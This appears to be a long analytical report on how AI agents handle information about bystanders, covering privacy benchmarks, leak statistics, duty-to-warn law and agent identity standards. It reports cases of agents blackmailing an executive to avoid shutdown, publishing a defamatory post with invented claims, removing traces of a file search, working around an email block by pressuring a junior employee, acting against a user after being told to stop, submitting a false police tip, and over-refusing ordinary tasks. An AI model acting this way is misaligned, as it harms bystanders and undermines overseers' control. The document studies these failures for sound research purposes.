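- **Planning.** It splits the task into steps and the data into the smallest useful pieces. It notes whom each piece is about, where it came from and why, and what each recipient already knows.
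- **Inference.** It simulates what each recipient could newly work out.
- **Flow analysis.** It compares each planned disclosure with the norms of the original setting, including disclosures to tools along the way.
- **Verdict.** It approves the plan, blocks it or consults the user, and it can send the plan back for revision. It blocks high-risk disclosures about other people however useful they would be.

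A separate agent then carries out the approved plan. The rule for high-risk disclosures is a side constraint that protects bystanders, but the software doesn't enforce it, so an agent can still depart from a good plan or follow a bad one.

To test the system, the researchers created PrivacyBench, a set of 986 sequences containing 5,873 tasks in email, calendars, notes and social media. New messages arrive between tasks, and each secret has a hidden list of people who may know it. Some secrets belong to users and some to other people, but the main results combine the two. Bystanders' secrets did leak in the pilot. When asked to share volunteers' details, an agent told a food bank's coordinator about someone's recovery from addiction.

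The table gives results for three of the six models, without and with PrivacyFlow. Usefulness is the average score for completing the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Sequences without a detected leak | Usefulness | Steps on which PrivacyFlow consulted the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.964 → 0.909 | 25.3% |
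| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 | 89.4% |

Across all six models, PrivacyFlow removed between 53% and 80% of the leaks on individual steps. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took about 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text. Its failures with that model usually happened because the plan shared more detail than the task required. In one case, it gave an exact street address to a recipient who only had to confirm a postcode. A vaguer description isn't always safe either. The phrase "medical hardship" went to a hospital, which could look up the patient's records.

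In the same test, a general instruction to protect the user's privacy changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the share went down. This seems to conflict with the success of Goel and Gurevych's prompts. The tests and most of the models differ, but a likely explanation is that their prompts tell the agent what to do before it writes, while a general instruction leaves it to notice the problem. An instruction about *the user's* privacy also gives a model little reason to consider Tom's.

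### A test that counts bystanders separately

Chen and colleagues attribute the focus on users to the software's design, which typically has a single role for human input, the "user". Test designers who start from that role naturally check whether the software protects that person's secrets.

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it counts disclosures about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions, separately from those about the user. In one part of the study, six models filled in ordinary web forms that didn't encourage them to give extra information, with ten attempts per model and form. The models disclosed almost nothing about other people when applying for a job or returning a purchase. But on a travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed 82% of the tracked details about other people and Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed 45%, while three of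 the models disclosed none. On a medical form, nearly every model disclosed all the tracked details about other people.

The medical result overstates the problem because the researchers counted any optional detail as unauthorised, even a relative's phone number, which clinics commonly ask for and many relatives would want them to have. Still, the pattern suggests that some agents fill in optional boxes just because they are empty, whereas a person booking a trip would more often leave them blank.

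An agent should also check the finished message, even if it planned carefully, because the plan and the message can differ. On websites designed to draw out extra information, agents that were told which sources they could use completed only 30% of tasks, and 77% of those still involved a disclosure. Inspecting each field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without further reducing the number of completed tasks.

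### Sensitive emails in the hands of an outsider

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live environment with email, chat and file storage. In one case, they set up an agent running on the Kimi K2.5 model to manage a fictional man's mailbox. The agent gave an outsider the full text of emails containing the man's social security number, bank account number and medical details.

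Nobody had marked these emails as secret. A label might have helped, but the agent had already treated the social security number as sensitive, since it declined to disclose the number by itself. Recognising the secret wasn't enough, because the agent didn't check for it again before sending a complete email that contained it. The *FORGETMENOT* tests found a similar weakness. Gemini leaked only 10% of identifiers, but in several other categories it leaked nearly everything at least once. A label also doesn't specify who may see something. The man's bank needs his account number, so marking it "secret" would be right for everyone except the bank.

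The person protected here was mainly the mailbox's owner, who would be the user. A separate incident in the study affected bystanders more. Another agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. The people who had written to that mailbox had no say in this and, outside an experiment, would probably never have found out.

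Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom else they affect and what they owe each of them. Listing the recipients and bystanders for each message is a modest substitute. The list doesn't verify a recipient's identity, so a mailbox agent must do that separately before it sends anything sensitive.

### What a clean test shows

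These cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. A deployer whose agent passes a test without leaking also can't conclude that it never leaks. Suppose the agent handles 300 trial messages and leaks nothing. If its true leak rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this. The result is therefore still compatible, though only barely, with a rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 leaks in a million tasks.

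As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a leak rule out leak rates above about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A deployer would need around 30,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues had at most ten attempts without a leak for each model and form, which is compatible with a leak rate of up to 26%. Some of their zero leak rates rest on even fewer attempts, because they counted only completed tasks.

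PrivacyBench shows how quickly leaks add up for a single user. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaks on 89.5% of steps but on only 52.9% of whole sequences, which average about six steps. That is close to the roughly 51% (0.895⁶) expected if leaks were independent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the test catches every leak. Three hundred versions of the same lunch scenario are weak evidence of how the agent handles a custody dispute. If the software that scores the test misses one leak in five, the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.25%, and the software will miss more if it checks only for stated secrets and not for what a recipient could infer. A deployer should therefore use a stress test like AgentCIBench to find weaknesses and a random sample of realistic tasks to estimate the rate, and report leaks about bystanders separately in both. The deployer should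 also repeat the tests because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, an agent that has passed an audit can behave differently after an update or when someone connects it to new tools.

### When the norms are unclear

The check depends on whether a disclosure fits its setting, and some researchers doubt that this has a clear answer for agents. A single task may take an agent through Maya's work mail, her family chats and her doctor's letters. Jenkins and colleagues report that 30 experts at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026 were divided over contextual integrity. Some argued that researchers should discard the theory because the spaces where agents act don't have well-defined norms yet. Others thought that its basic idea was sound but that researchers had to find new ways to apply it. Agents also help shape the norms they are supposed to follow. If they routinely explain why a guest doesn't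 drink, restaurants may come to expect an explanation.

Existing tests don't answer this objection, because their designers decide the norms in advance. In PrivacyBench, a language model generates both the story and the list of people who may know each secret. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that judgments like theirs may vary between cultures, organisations and users. Two people checked a sample of their results and agreed closely with the automatic scoring, but that shows only that a leak is easy to recognise once someone has defined it.

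One reply is that an agent may work across many settings, but each message still has particular recipients and each fact still has a source. Daniel explained himself to a colleague in a private message, and that remains true when the agent gains access to Maya's family chats. Another reply is that many failures are clear-cut. Hardly anyone thinks a manager should put personnel secrets about three employees into an update for a colleague, whichever theory of privacy they prefer.

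Uncertainty is also a reason to leave out most details, since the agent can add a fact later but can't take one back. The nut allergy is an exception, because leaving it out would be dangerous.

These replies work well for familiar errands such as booking a table. They are weaker for new kinds of exchange, such as a restaurant's own agent asking Maya's agent for a profile of each guest. Somebody has to set a norm for such exchanges, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds it unclear who bears that responsibility under the EU's AI Act. Model developers rarely see the setting in which a disclosure happens. Deployers are closer to it, but the Act mostly calls for them to deal with data risks beforehand. Until that changes, a deployer can write down its own norms for its agents' most common exchanges and let the people affected object to them.

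### The cost of refusing and asking

An agent can avoid leaks by doing very little. On AgentCIBench, GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them. Among those it attempted, the leak rate was 32.4%, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7. Goel and Gurevych also tried a separate filter that removed sensitive items from finished messages without knowing the task. Such a filter would probably remove the nut allergy. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

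When a privacy safeguard causes a task to fail, the task often wasn't risky to begin with. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it also caused 240 new task failures. In 201 of those, the agent had leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow. Most were messages that omitted something important. Maya might not notice such an omission until she arrived at a restaurant that was expecting six people.

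Asking the user avoids some of these errors but takes up her time. An agent that performed twenty steps a day for Maya would interrupt her about eighteen times a day at GPT-5.4's rate in the PrivacyFlow test, and about four times a week at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. Jenkins and colleagues compare constant requests for consent to cookie banners. They suggest that an agent learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected course, though nobody yet knows how large a departure should prompt a question.

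Another limitation of asking is that the user can't waive a bystander's claim. When Staab and colleagues counted every disclosure the user approved as acceptable, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that were both free of leaks and reasonably useful rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the approvals came from a simulated user that accepted most of what the agent proposed. Although Maya can't waive Daniel's claim, her answer is still useful as evidence, because she may know that he has told the whole team about his medication.

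The agent should therefore leave out unneeded details without asking, and ask only about facts that the recipient seems to need but the bystander might not want to share. For the lunch, it probably needs to ask only about the rum dessert.

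## Acting on what it learns: exposure, pressure and reports

An agent that tells the restaurant too much about Daniel while booking a table harms him by accident. Agents can also act against people because of what they learn about them. An agent could publish that Daniel takes medication, or threaten to reveal it unless he does what it asks. If he flies light aircraft at weekends, it could report him to the aviation authority.

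These acts go wrong for different reasons. Published information can reach anyone, and nobody can reliably undo that. Using information as leverage may involve no disclosure at all, because if the threat works, the information stays secret. Reporting is sometimes right, and it does the most damage when the report is false.

### Publishing: the attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands each change. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a blog post with his name in the title. The post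 accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy.

Much of the information the agent used was already public. Shambaugh had turned the code down in an open discussion, and anyone can read his record of contributions. But the agent also claimed that its code had "threatened him", a motive it had no way of knowing, and presented invented details as facts. It left out context that would have helped him. Shambaugh had set the task aside as practice for new programmers, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change himself.

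The case supports Nissenbaum's objection to the slogan "public is public". Shambaugh's contributions were public so that other people could use and check the code. The agent used them to build a case against his character.

The agent apparently had a privacy rule. The person who deployed it later released the file that defined its personality, which Shambaugh reproduces. The file told the agent not to leak anything private and, in coarser words, not to be unpleasant, and said that everything else was "fair game". It also told the agent not to back down when it was right. The privacy rule would not have stopped the attack, because the attack used public records and invented claims and leaked nothing private. A deployer therefore needs a separate rule that no agent publishes claims about a named person until a human has read them.

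About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article. The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

It is fairly clear that the deployer should answer for this, but reaching them is much harder. They came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, they said they had neither commissioned the post nor read it beforehand. But they had routinely told the agent to answer comments without asking them, and they left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance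 that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

Under the standard Ayres and Balkin propose, these odds matter less than they seem to. A deployer who gives an agent a combative personality and a public blog, and then stops reading what it writes, hasn't taken reasonable care, whether or not they wanted an attack. American defamation law largely protects opinions, so a claim by Shambaugh would have to rest on the invented facts. He would also need someone to sue, and no single company could see everything the agent was doing, because it ran on the deployer's own set-up and switched between models from several providers.

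### Leverage: the blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether models would use a secret as leverage. The researchers gave each model a goal and control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to do anything with this information. Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, the highest rate according to The Jerusalem Post, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

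Blackmail puzzles legal theorists because it can combine two acts that are lawful on their own. In many places a person may reveal an affair or ask for a favour, but may not offer silence in exchange for the favour. James Lindgren's *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984) argues that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to other people. In the experiment, the executive's wife had the best claim to know about the affair, and the model used her interest in knowing to protect itself.

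Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. The mailbox was small, so the affair stood out, and the researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to avoid the shutdown. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was being tested. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would do this in an ordinary mailbox. The experiment does show that the models could find a use for a private fact without being prompted to. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

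Later models do much better on the same test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that the company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score. But in its documentation for that model, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic warned against relying on these scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That suggests a large improvement since Claude Opus 4, though a smaller one than the perfect scores imply.

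For bystanders, a user who wants leverage is probably a more realistic danger than a model trying to protect itself. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched an ex-wife's synced files to build a dossier for the user's divorce settlement, then removed the traces. In another, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Removing a model's tendency to protect itself would not prevent these cases, because the model was doing what the user wanted.

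A developer can write a fairly simple side constraint under which an agent never makes silence about someone's private life conditional on what that person does. The constraint would still let Maya's agent tell a client that she will sue over an unpaid invoice, since that threat concerns the debt itself. It needs no exception for emergencies, because if a secret is dangerous enough that someone else has to know it, offering to keep it quiet for a favour is also wrong.

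### Reporting: the false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site with a form for tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model sent a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

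Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police told reporters that Anthropic informed them of it on a Wednesday. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) places that Wednesday in the week of the company's public report, which would make it 7 October. The tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and the police learned of it nine days later. They called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

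Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is true, but only because the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Otherwise, detectives might have looked for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned someone who lived near that street. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

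The model wasn't trying to expose a criminal, so the incident is poor evidence about whether agents will report people they suspect. Evidence on that question comes from simulations. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* discusses earlier tests in which models tried to contact the police about apparent crimes. O'Reilly knew of no such case outside research.

In the newer simulations by Lynch and colleagues, a founder named Marcus is closing his company. He has paid himself $35,000 and wants his agent to send investors a final figure that hides the payment. In some runs, the agent helped him. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in a way that could hide evidence in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In other runs, GPT-5.5 acted against Marcus. In one, it sent the misleading notice, then passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. After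 Marcus told it to stop, it waited until he was away and warned the investors. The same model can therefore help its user hide misconduct or act against the user to expose it, and a developer who trains against only one of these failures may make the other more common.

In another scenario, an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Across all 13 models, the agent sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs. In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 got around a block on its email to outside auditors by giving the evidence to Jenny, a frightened junior employee, keeping her informed of the stakes and helping her word a post to outside researchers. Jenny would have borne the consequences. A rule that stops an agent from reporting also has to cover persuading someone else to report.

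### What the companies tell their models about reporting

Anthropic accepts in the constitution that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after trying everything else. For now, though, it wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because it thinks Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from AI systems. It admits that this restriction may fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do. If Claude thinks it should depart from its principals' wishes, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

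OpenAI's Model Spec, as Lynch and colleagues quote it, leads to a similar result. The model must not take on the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" (whistleblowing is given as an example). It should instead refuse to help with a crime.

These rules mostly concern misconduct by the people the agent works for. They don't settle what the agent should do when it learns that one bystander is about to hurt another. Suppose Maya's agent is searching for food preferences and opens an unread message from Priya. Priya writes that Tom has threatened to hurt his wife when she collects her things on Saturday, and that she, Priya, doesn't know what to do. If the agent treats this as irrelevant to the lunch and moves on, it might be Sunday before any human reads the message.

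### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known legal answer to this kind of problem is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from abroad. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. The officers held him briefly, thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

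People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. California's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient creates an exception. If a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court recognised the value of confidentiality but held that it gives way when the public is in danger.

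The duty has limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he did. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states permit therapists to warn but don't require it, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt the duty.

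Two of the judges in *Tarasoff* had doubts that matter even more for software. Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that patients who expected disclosure would stop confiding in therapists or avoid treatment. Justice Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable because they had predicted violence. But he objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted but didn't, since he thought psychiatric predictions of violence were too unreliable.

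### Does the duty transfer to an agent?

The moral reason behind *Tarasoff* applies to Priya's message, because someone knows that a particular person is in danger and could prevent the harm with little effort. If Ines had opened that message while planning the lunch, Maya would expect her to mention it at once, and Tom's interest in keeping his marriage private wouldn't change that.

The legal reason applies much less well. The court relied on a professional relationship with the dangerous person, and Maya's agent has no relationship with Tom. Moore had also talked to Poddar over several sessions and could ask him what he meant. The agent has only a few sentences from someone who heard about a threat second-hand. It can't question Tom, and it may not have the earlier messages that would show whether Priya exaggerates. It also needs to recognise violent language that isn't a threat, such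 as "I'm going to kill Daniel" in a thread about a missed deadline, or lines from song lyrics, game chats and drafts of crime novels.

An agent's duty to act on danger should cover only what it comes across while doing its task. If it also had to look for threats, it would have to read everyone's messages all the time, and the people in them would lose most of the protection they get from narrow searches.

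A therapist who misjudges patients affects a few dozen people, but a model that misreads a certain kind of joke will misread it in every mailbox where it appears.

### A hypothetical example: one real threat in 10,000 mailboxes

In a hypothetical example, a provider's agents work in a million mailboxes, 100 of which contain evidence that somebody is planning serious violence. The agents detect 99 of the 100, but they also raise a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,900 mailboxes, which is 9,999 false alarms. Although the agents are right about 99% of each kind of mailbox, only 99 of their 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1 in 100.

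| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

This happens because real threats are rare, so even a small error rate among harmless mailboxes produces far more false alarms than true ones. Detecting the last of the 100 threats would hardly change the result. The agents would have to raise only a hundredth as many false alarms for even half of their reports to be true.

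The *Tarasoff* majority thought that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable for the sake of saving lives. Whether that holds here depends on what happens after an alarm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is true, *B* the benefit of acting on a true one and *C* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* at about 1%, *B* has to be about 100 times *C*. Telling Maya "You may want to read Priya's message now" easily meets this condition, since a false alarm takes a minute of her time. A police visit to Tom may not, because it could frighten his family, get him fired or end in violence.

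Having employees check every alarm would help, but at ten minutes each, 10,098 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. The reviewers would also read private messages from thousands of mailboxes in which nobody had planned anything.

### An order of responses

The calculation supports starting with responses that do little harm if the agent is wrong, and requiring stronger evidence for each further step.

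| Response | What justifies it | If the user is the suspected wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop helping with the harmful part | It reveals nothing to outsiders, and the user can correct a mistake | Decline openly, without altering or deleting any records |
| Tell the user | She knows the people and can ask questions | Say what it won't do, but leave out details that could endanger a victim |
| Tell a responsible human at the deployer | That person can investigate and has the authority to act | Use this route if the deployer set it up and told users about it |
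| Report outside | Someone identifiable is in serious danger, and nobody closer can act in time | Leave it to a human, unless the deployer has authorised the agent to make this kind of report |

**Stopping** needs the least evidence. By refusing to send the notice, Marcus's agent would have kept the false figure from the investors without showing anyone his files. The refusal has to be open. An agent that pretends to help while deliberately doing the work badly deceives its user, who then can't correct the agent's suspicion if it is wrong. Anthropic allows Claude to keep its reasons to itself when that is prudent, as long as it makes clear that it isn't helping.

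For Priya's message, telling Maya is probably enough. She can ring Priya, who can warn Tom's wife, and either of them can call the police. It matters that somebody reaches the person in danger, because in the Berkeley case the police knew about the threat but Tarasoff did not. The agent should put the message at the top of its reply, quote the relevant words, and say that it hasn't contacted anyone. It can add the emergency number. After that it should answer Maya's questions but not keep pressing her with new reasons to act, the way Jenny was pressed.

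Telling Maya doesn't work if the danger comes from her. Suppose she has been writing furious notes about Daniel and asks the agent to find out where he lives and which evenings he is alone. The agent should refuse to look. It shouldn't explain which of her notes led it to refuse, because that would mainly teach her what to leave out next time. She may have an innocent reason, such as planning a surprise party, but in that case the refusal does her little harm.

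At work, the agent can then turn to **a responsible human at the deployer**, such as a compliance officer. This is the first response that bypasses the user, so the deployer should tell staff in advance what kinds of findings the agent will report and to whom. The officer can check the original messages, hear the user's side and take responsibility for the decision. The agent should send only evidence that bears on the danger, which would almost never include Daniel's medication. At home there may be no deployer, and the nearest equivalent is the provider's safety team. But that team doesn't know the people involved, and a provider that routinely sent it private messages would be conducting surveillance. Only serious threats against identifiable people seem to justify reporting to it.

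The person at the deployer may be involved in the wrongdoing, as in the simulated AI company, where leadership had already told the agent to drop the matter. The agent can still refuse to hide or destroy evidence, and it can answer truthfully if an authorized auditor asks. Sometimes this will not be enough. Marcus's investors could lose money that a warning would have saved, and in a worse case someone could die.

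**Outside reports** should come from humans for now. The two companies' rules are right about this, mainly because so many reports would be false and the people accused would have little chance to reply. But a deployer can authorise specific reports in advance where the danger is common and the evidence is good. For example, a care service could let its agent call an ambulance when a client writes that she has fallen and can't get up, and nobody on duty answers. She is identifiable, she has described the danger herself, and an unnecessary ambulance does far less harm than a false accusation.

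## Answering for it: notice, records and redress

Suppose Maya's employer provides an agent for its staff, and Maya asks it to book the farewell lunch. The agent attaches Daniel's old message to its email to the restaurant, whose events manager plays tennis with Daniel's boss. Six weeks later the boss takes Daniel off a long client trip "until you're better", which costs him a $2,000 bonus.

Daniel told only Maya about the medication, so he will think she gossiped. Maya will honestly deny it, because she never read the email. If Daniel does suspect software, he can't tell whether the leak came from Maya's agent, his boss's or somebody else's, and he has no contract with any of the companies behind them.

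| What Daniel needs in order to complain | Proposals that would supply it |
|---|---|
| To find out that a leak happened | Incident reports and notice to the people affected |
| To know that an agent was involved, and whose | Disclosure, agent identifiers and authenticated delegation |
| Evidence of what it read and sent | Activity logs |
| Someone who has to reply to him | A contact point for non-users |
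| Compensation | A liability rule that he can meet |

Two other proposals, audits and machine-readable refusals, aim to prevent leaks, including those that no victim ever discovers.

### Disclosing that an AI is acting

The simplest measure is a line in the email such as "Sent by an AI agent working for Maya", with an address where a person will reply. An events manager who saw that line might have asked Maya whether she meant to share the attachment.

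Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule covers the restaurant's staff but not Daniel, since the agent only read his message. It also doesn't require the agent to name the person it works for.

Many agents use their user's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online login, warns that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in any log. Its members report that private equity firms have AI assistants reading files and email under a partner's login, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. If Maya's employer did the same, an investigator might never find out whether Maya or the agent attached Daniel's message.

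Disclosure can also expose the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives examples of people with private reasons for using an agent, such as a disability that makes websites hard to navigate or a job search they are hiding from a current client. She points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. An agent could likewise identify itself as an agent in its emails and give a contact address, while the provider holds the user's name and releases it only to someone with a good reason to ask.

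### Identifiers and authenticated delegation

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to what an agent does, to show that an AI agent is involved and which one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds ways to bind an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. This would work rather like a number plate. Daniel couldn't read the owner's name from the identifier, but a regulator or court could get it from whoever issued the identifier.

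Tobin South and colleagues worked out how a user could prove that she had authorised an agent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises the aim as delegation that is "authenticated, authorized, and auditable". In their design, one digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third links the two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. A calendar server that receives these tokens can check that they are genuine, refuse anything outside the permission, and record that Maya's agent made the request, not Maya herself.

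Such a record would help Daniel at Maya's mail server, where it could show that the agent opened his message. It wouldn't help him at the restaurant, because ordinary email doesn't carry these tokens. An agent can also pass part of its task to a helper agent, which may pass it on again. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes repeated delegation and agents that serve several users at once among the cases that authorisation systems need to handle.

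Identifiers create a privacy problem of their own. If Maya's agent showed the same code to every restaurant, clinic and employer, those recipients could combine their records and learn a lot about her and the people she writes about. Flanagan is particularly worried about this. Login systems already partly solve the problem by giving each recipient a different code that only the issuer can link to the others.

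### What standards bodies had done by late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up agent identity in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing login and access standards to agents, so that organisations can tell agents from people, link each agent to a user and record what it does. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

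In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them, and criticised people for giving agents their passwords. An industry group takes the same position in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). NIST followed up in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project itself is still collecting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI stands for "super intelligence".)

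So organisations already have usable parts, such as the OAuth 2.0 standard for granting limited access to an account, and NIST is working on how to put them together. But the project starts with agents inside organisations, and Booth and colleagues leave agents used by individuals for possible later work. The project could help Maya's employer trace the leak, but it wouldn't help a restaurant that gets an email from somebody's private agent. NIST describes consumer agents as a harder case, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may mistake it for the customer. The FIDO standards body is looking at credentials that bind an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

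Progress elsewhere is similar. At the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco, engineers held a "birds of a feather" session on tracing delegation between agents. The organisation uses these sessions to decide whether a topic deserves formal work. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government also lacks a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

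### Logs, reports and someone to write to

To support Daniel's complaint, a log has to show which messages the agent opened, what it sent, to whom, and on whose instruction. Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's inputs came from, which would link the email sent to the restaurant back to Daniel's message. The log must also be hard to alter. One common method stores with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the code stored with the next one.

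Getting the records is often a bigger obstacle than what they contain. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent can combine a model, a search tool and outside services from several suppliers, so a different company may hold the logs an investigator needs. Before signing a contract, deployers should settle who has to produce which records, because Daniel can't negotiate it afterwards.

Incident reporting doesn't depend on the victim noticing the leak. Under the GDPR, an employer that learns of a leak must tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell Daniel if the risk to him is high. Nobody has this duty towards him when Maya uses a private agent at home and the provider is only a processor. A provider could voluntarily follow the same rules when a home user's agent leaks data.

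Daniel also needs somewhere to complain. A contact point for non-users should be a web page that works without an account, accepts an agent's identifier or a copy of a suspicious email, and leads to a person with access to the logs. That person would first stop the system from deleting the relevant entries. Existing help pages may not be enough, because non-users have no account for support staff to look up.

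Audits help find leaks that neither the company nor the victim has noticed. An auditor could avoid reading anyone's real mail by using a test with invented data, such as PrivacyBench. Jenkins and colleagues ask who should monitor an agent after it is certified, and who should have the power to suspend approval if an update makes it worse. A bad audit result does little for Daniel if nobody can suspend the agent's approval.

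### Refusals that software can read

Daniel might prefer to prevent the leak. Suppose his mail program could attach a hidden label to each message, meaning "agents may read this for the recipient, but may not store it, pass it on or train on it". Maya's agent would check the label before doing any of those things.

Website owners have had something like this since 1994. They can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but compliance is voluntary. Browsers later offered a "Do Not Track" setting, which largely failed. When Microsoft switched it on by default in 2012, an advertising industry group said that companies didn't have to honour a choice that users hadn't made. Do Not Track's successor, Global Privacy Control, has done better because California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics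 chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to honour these requests.

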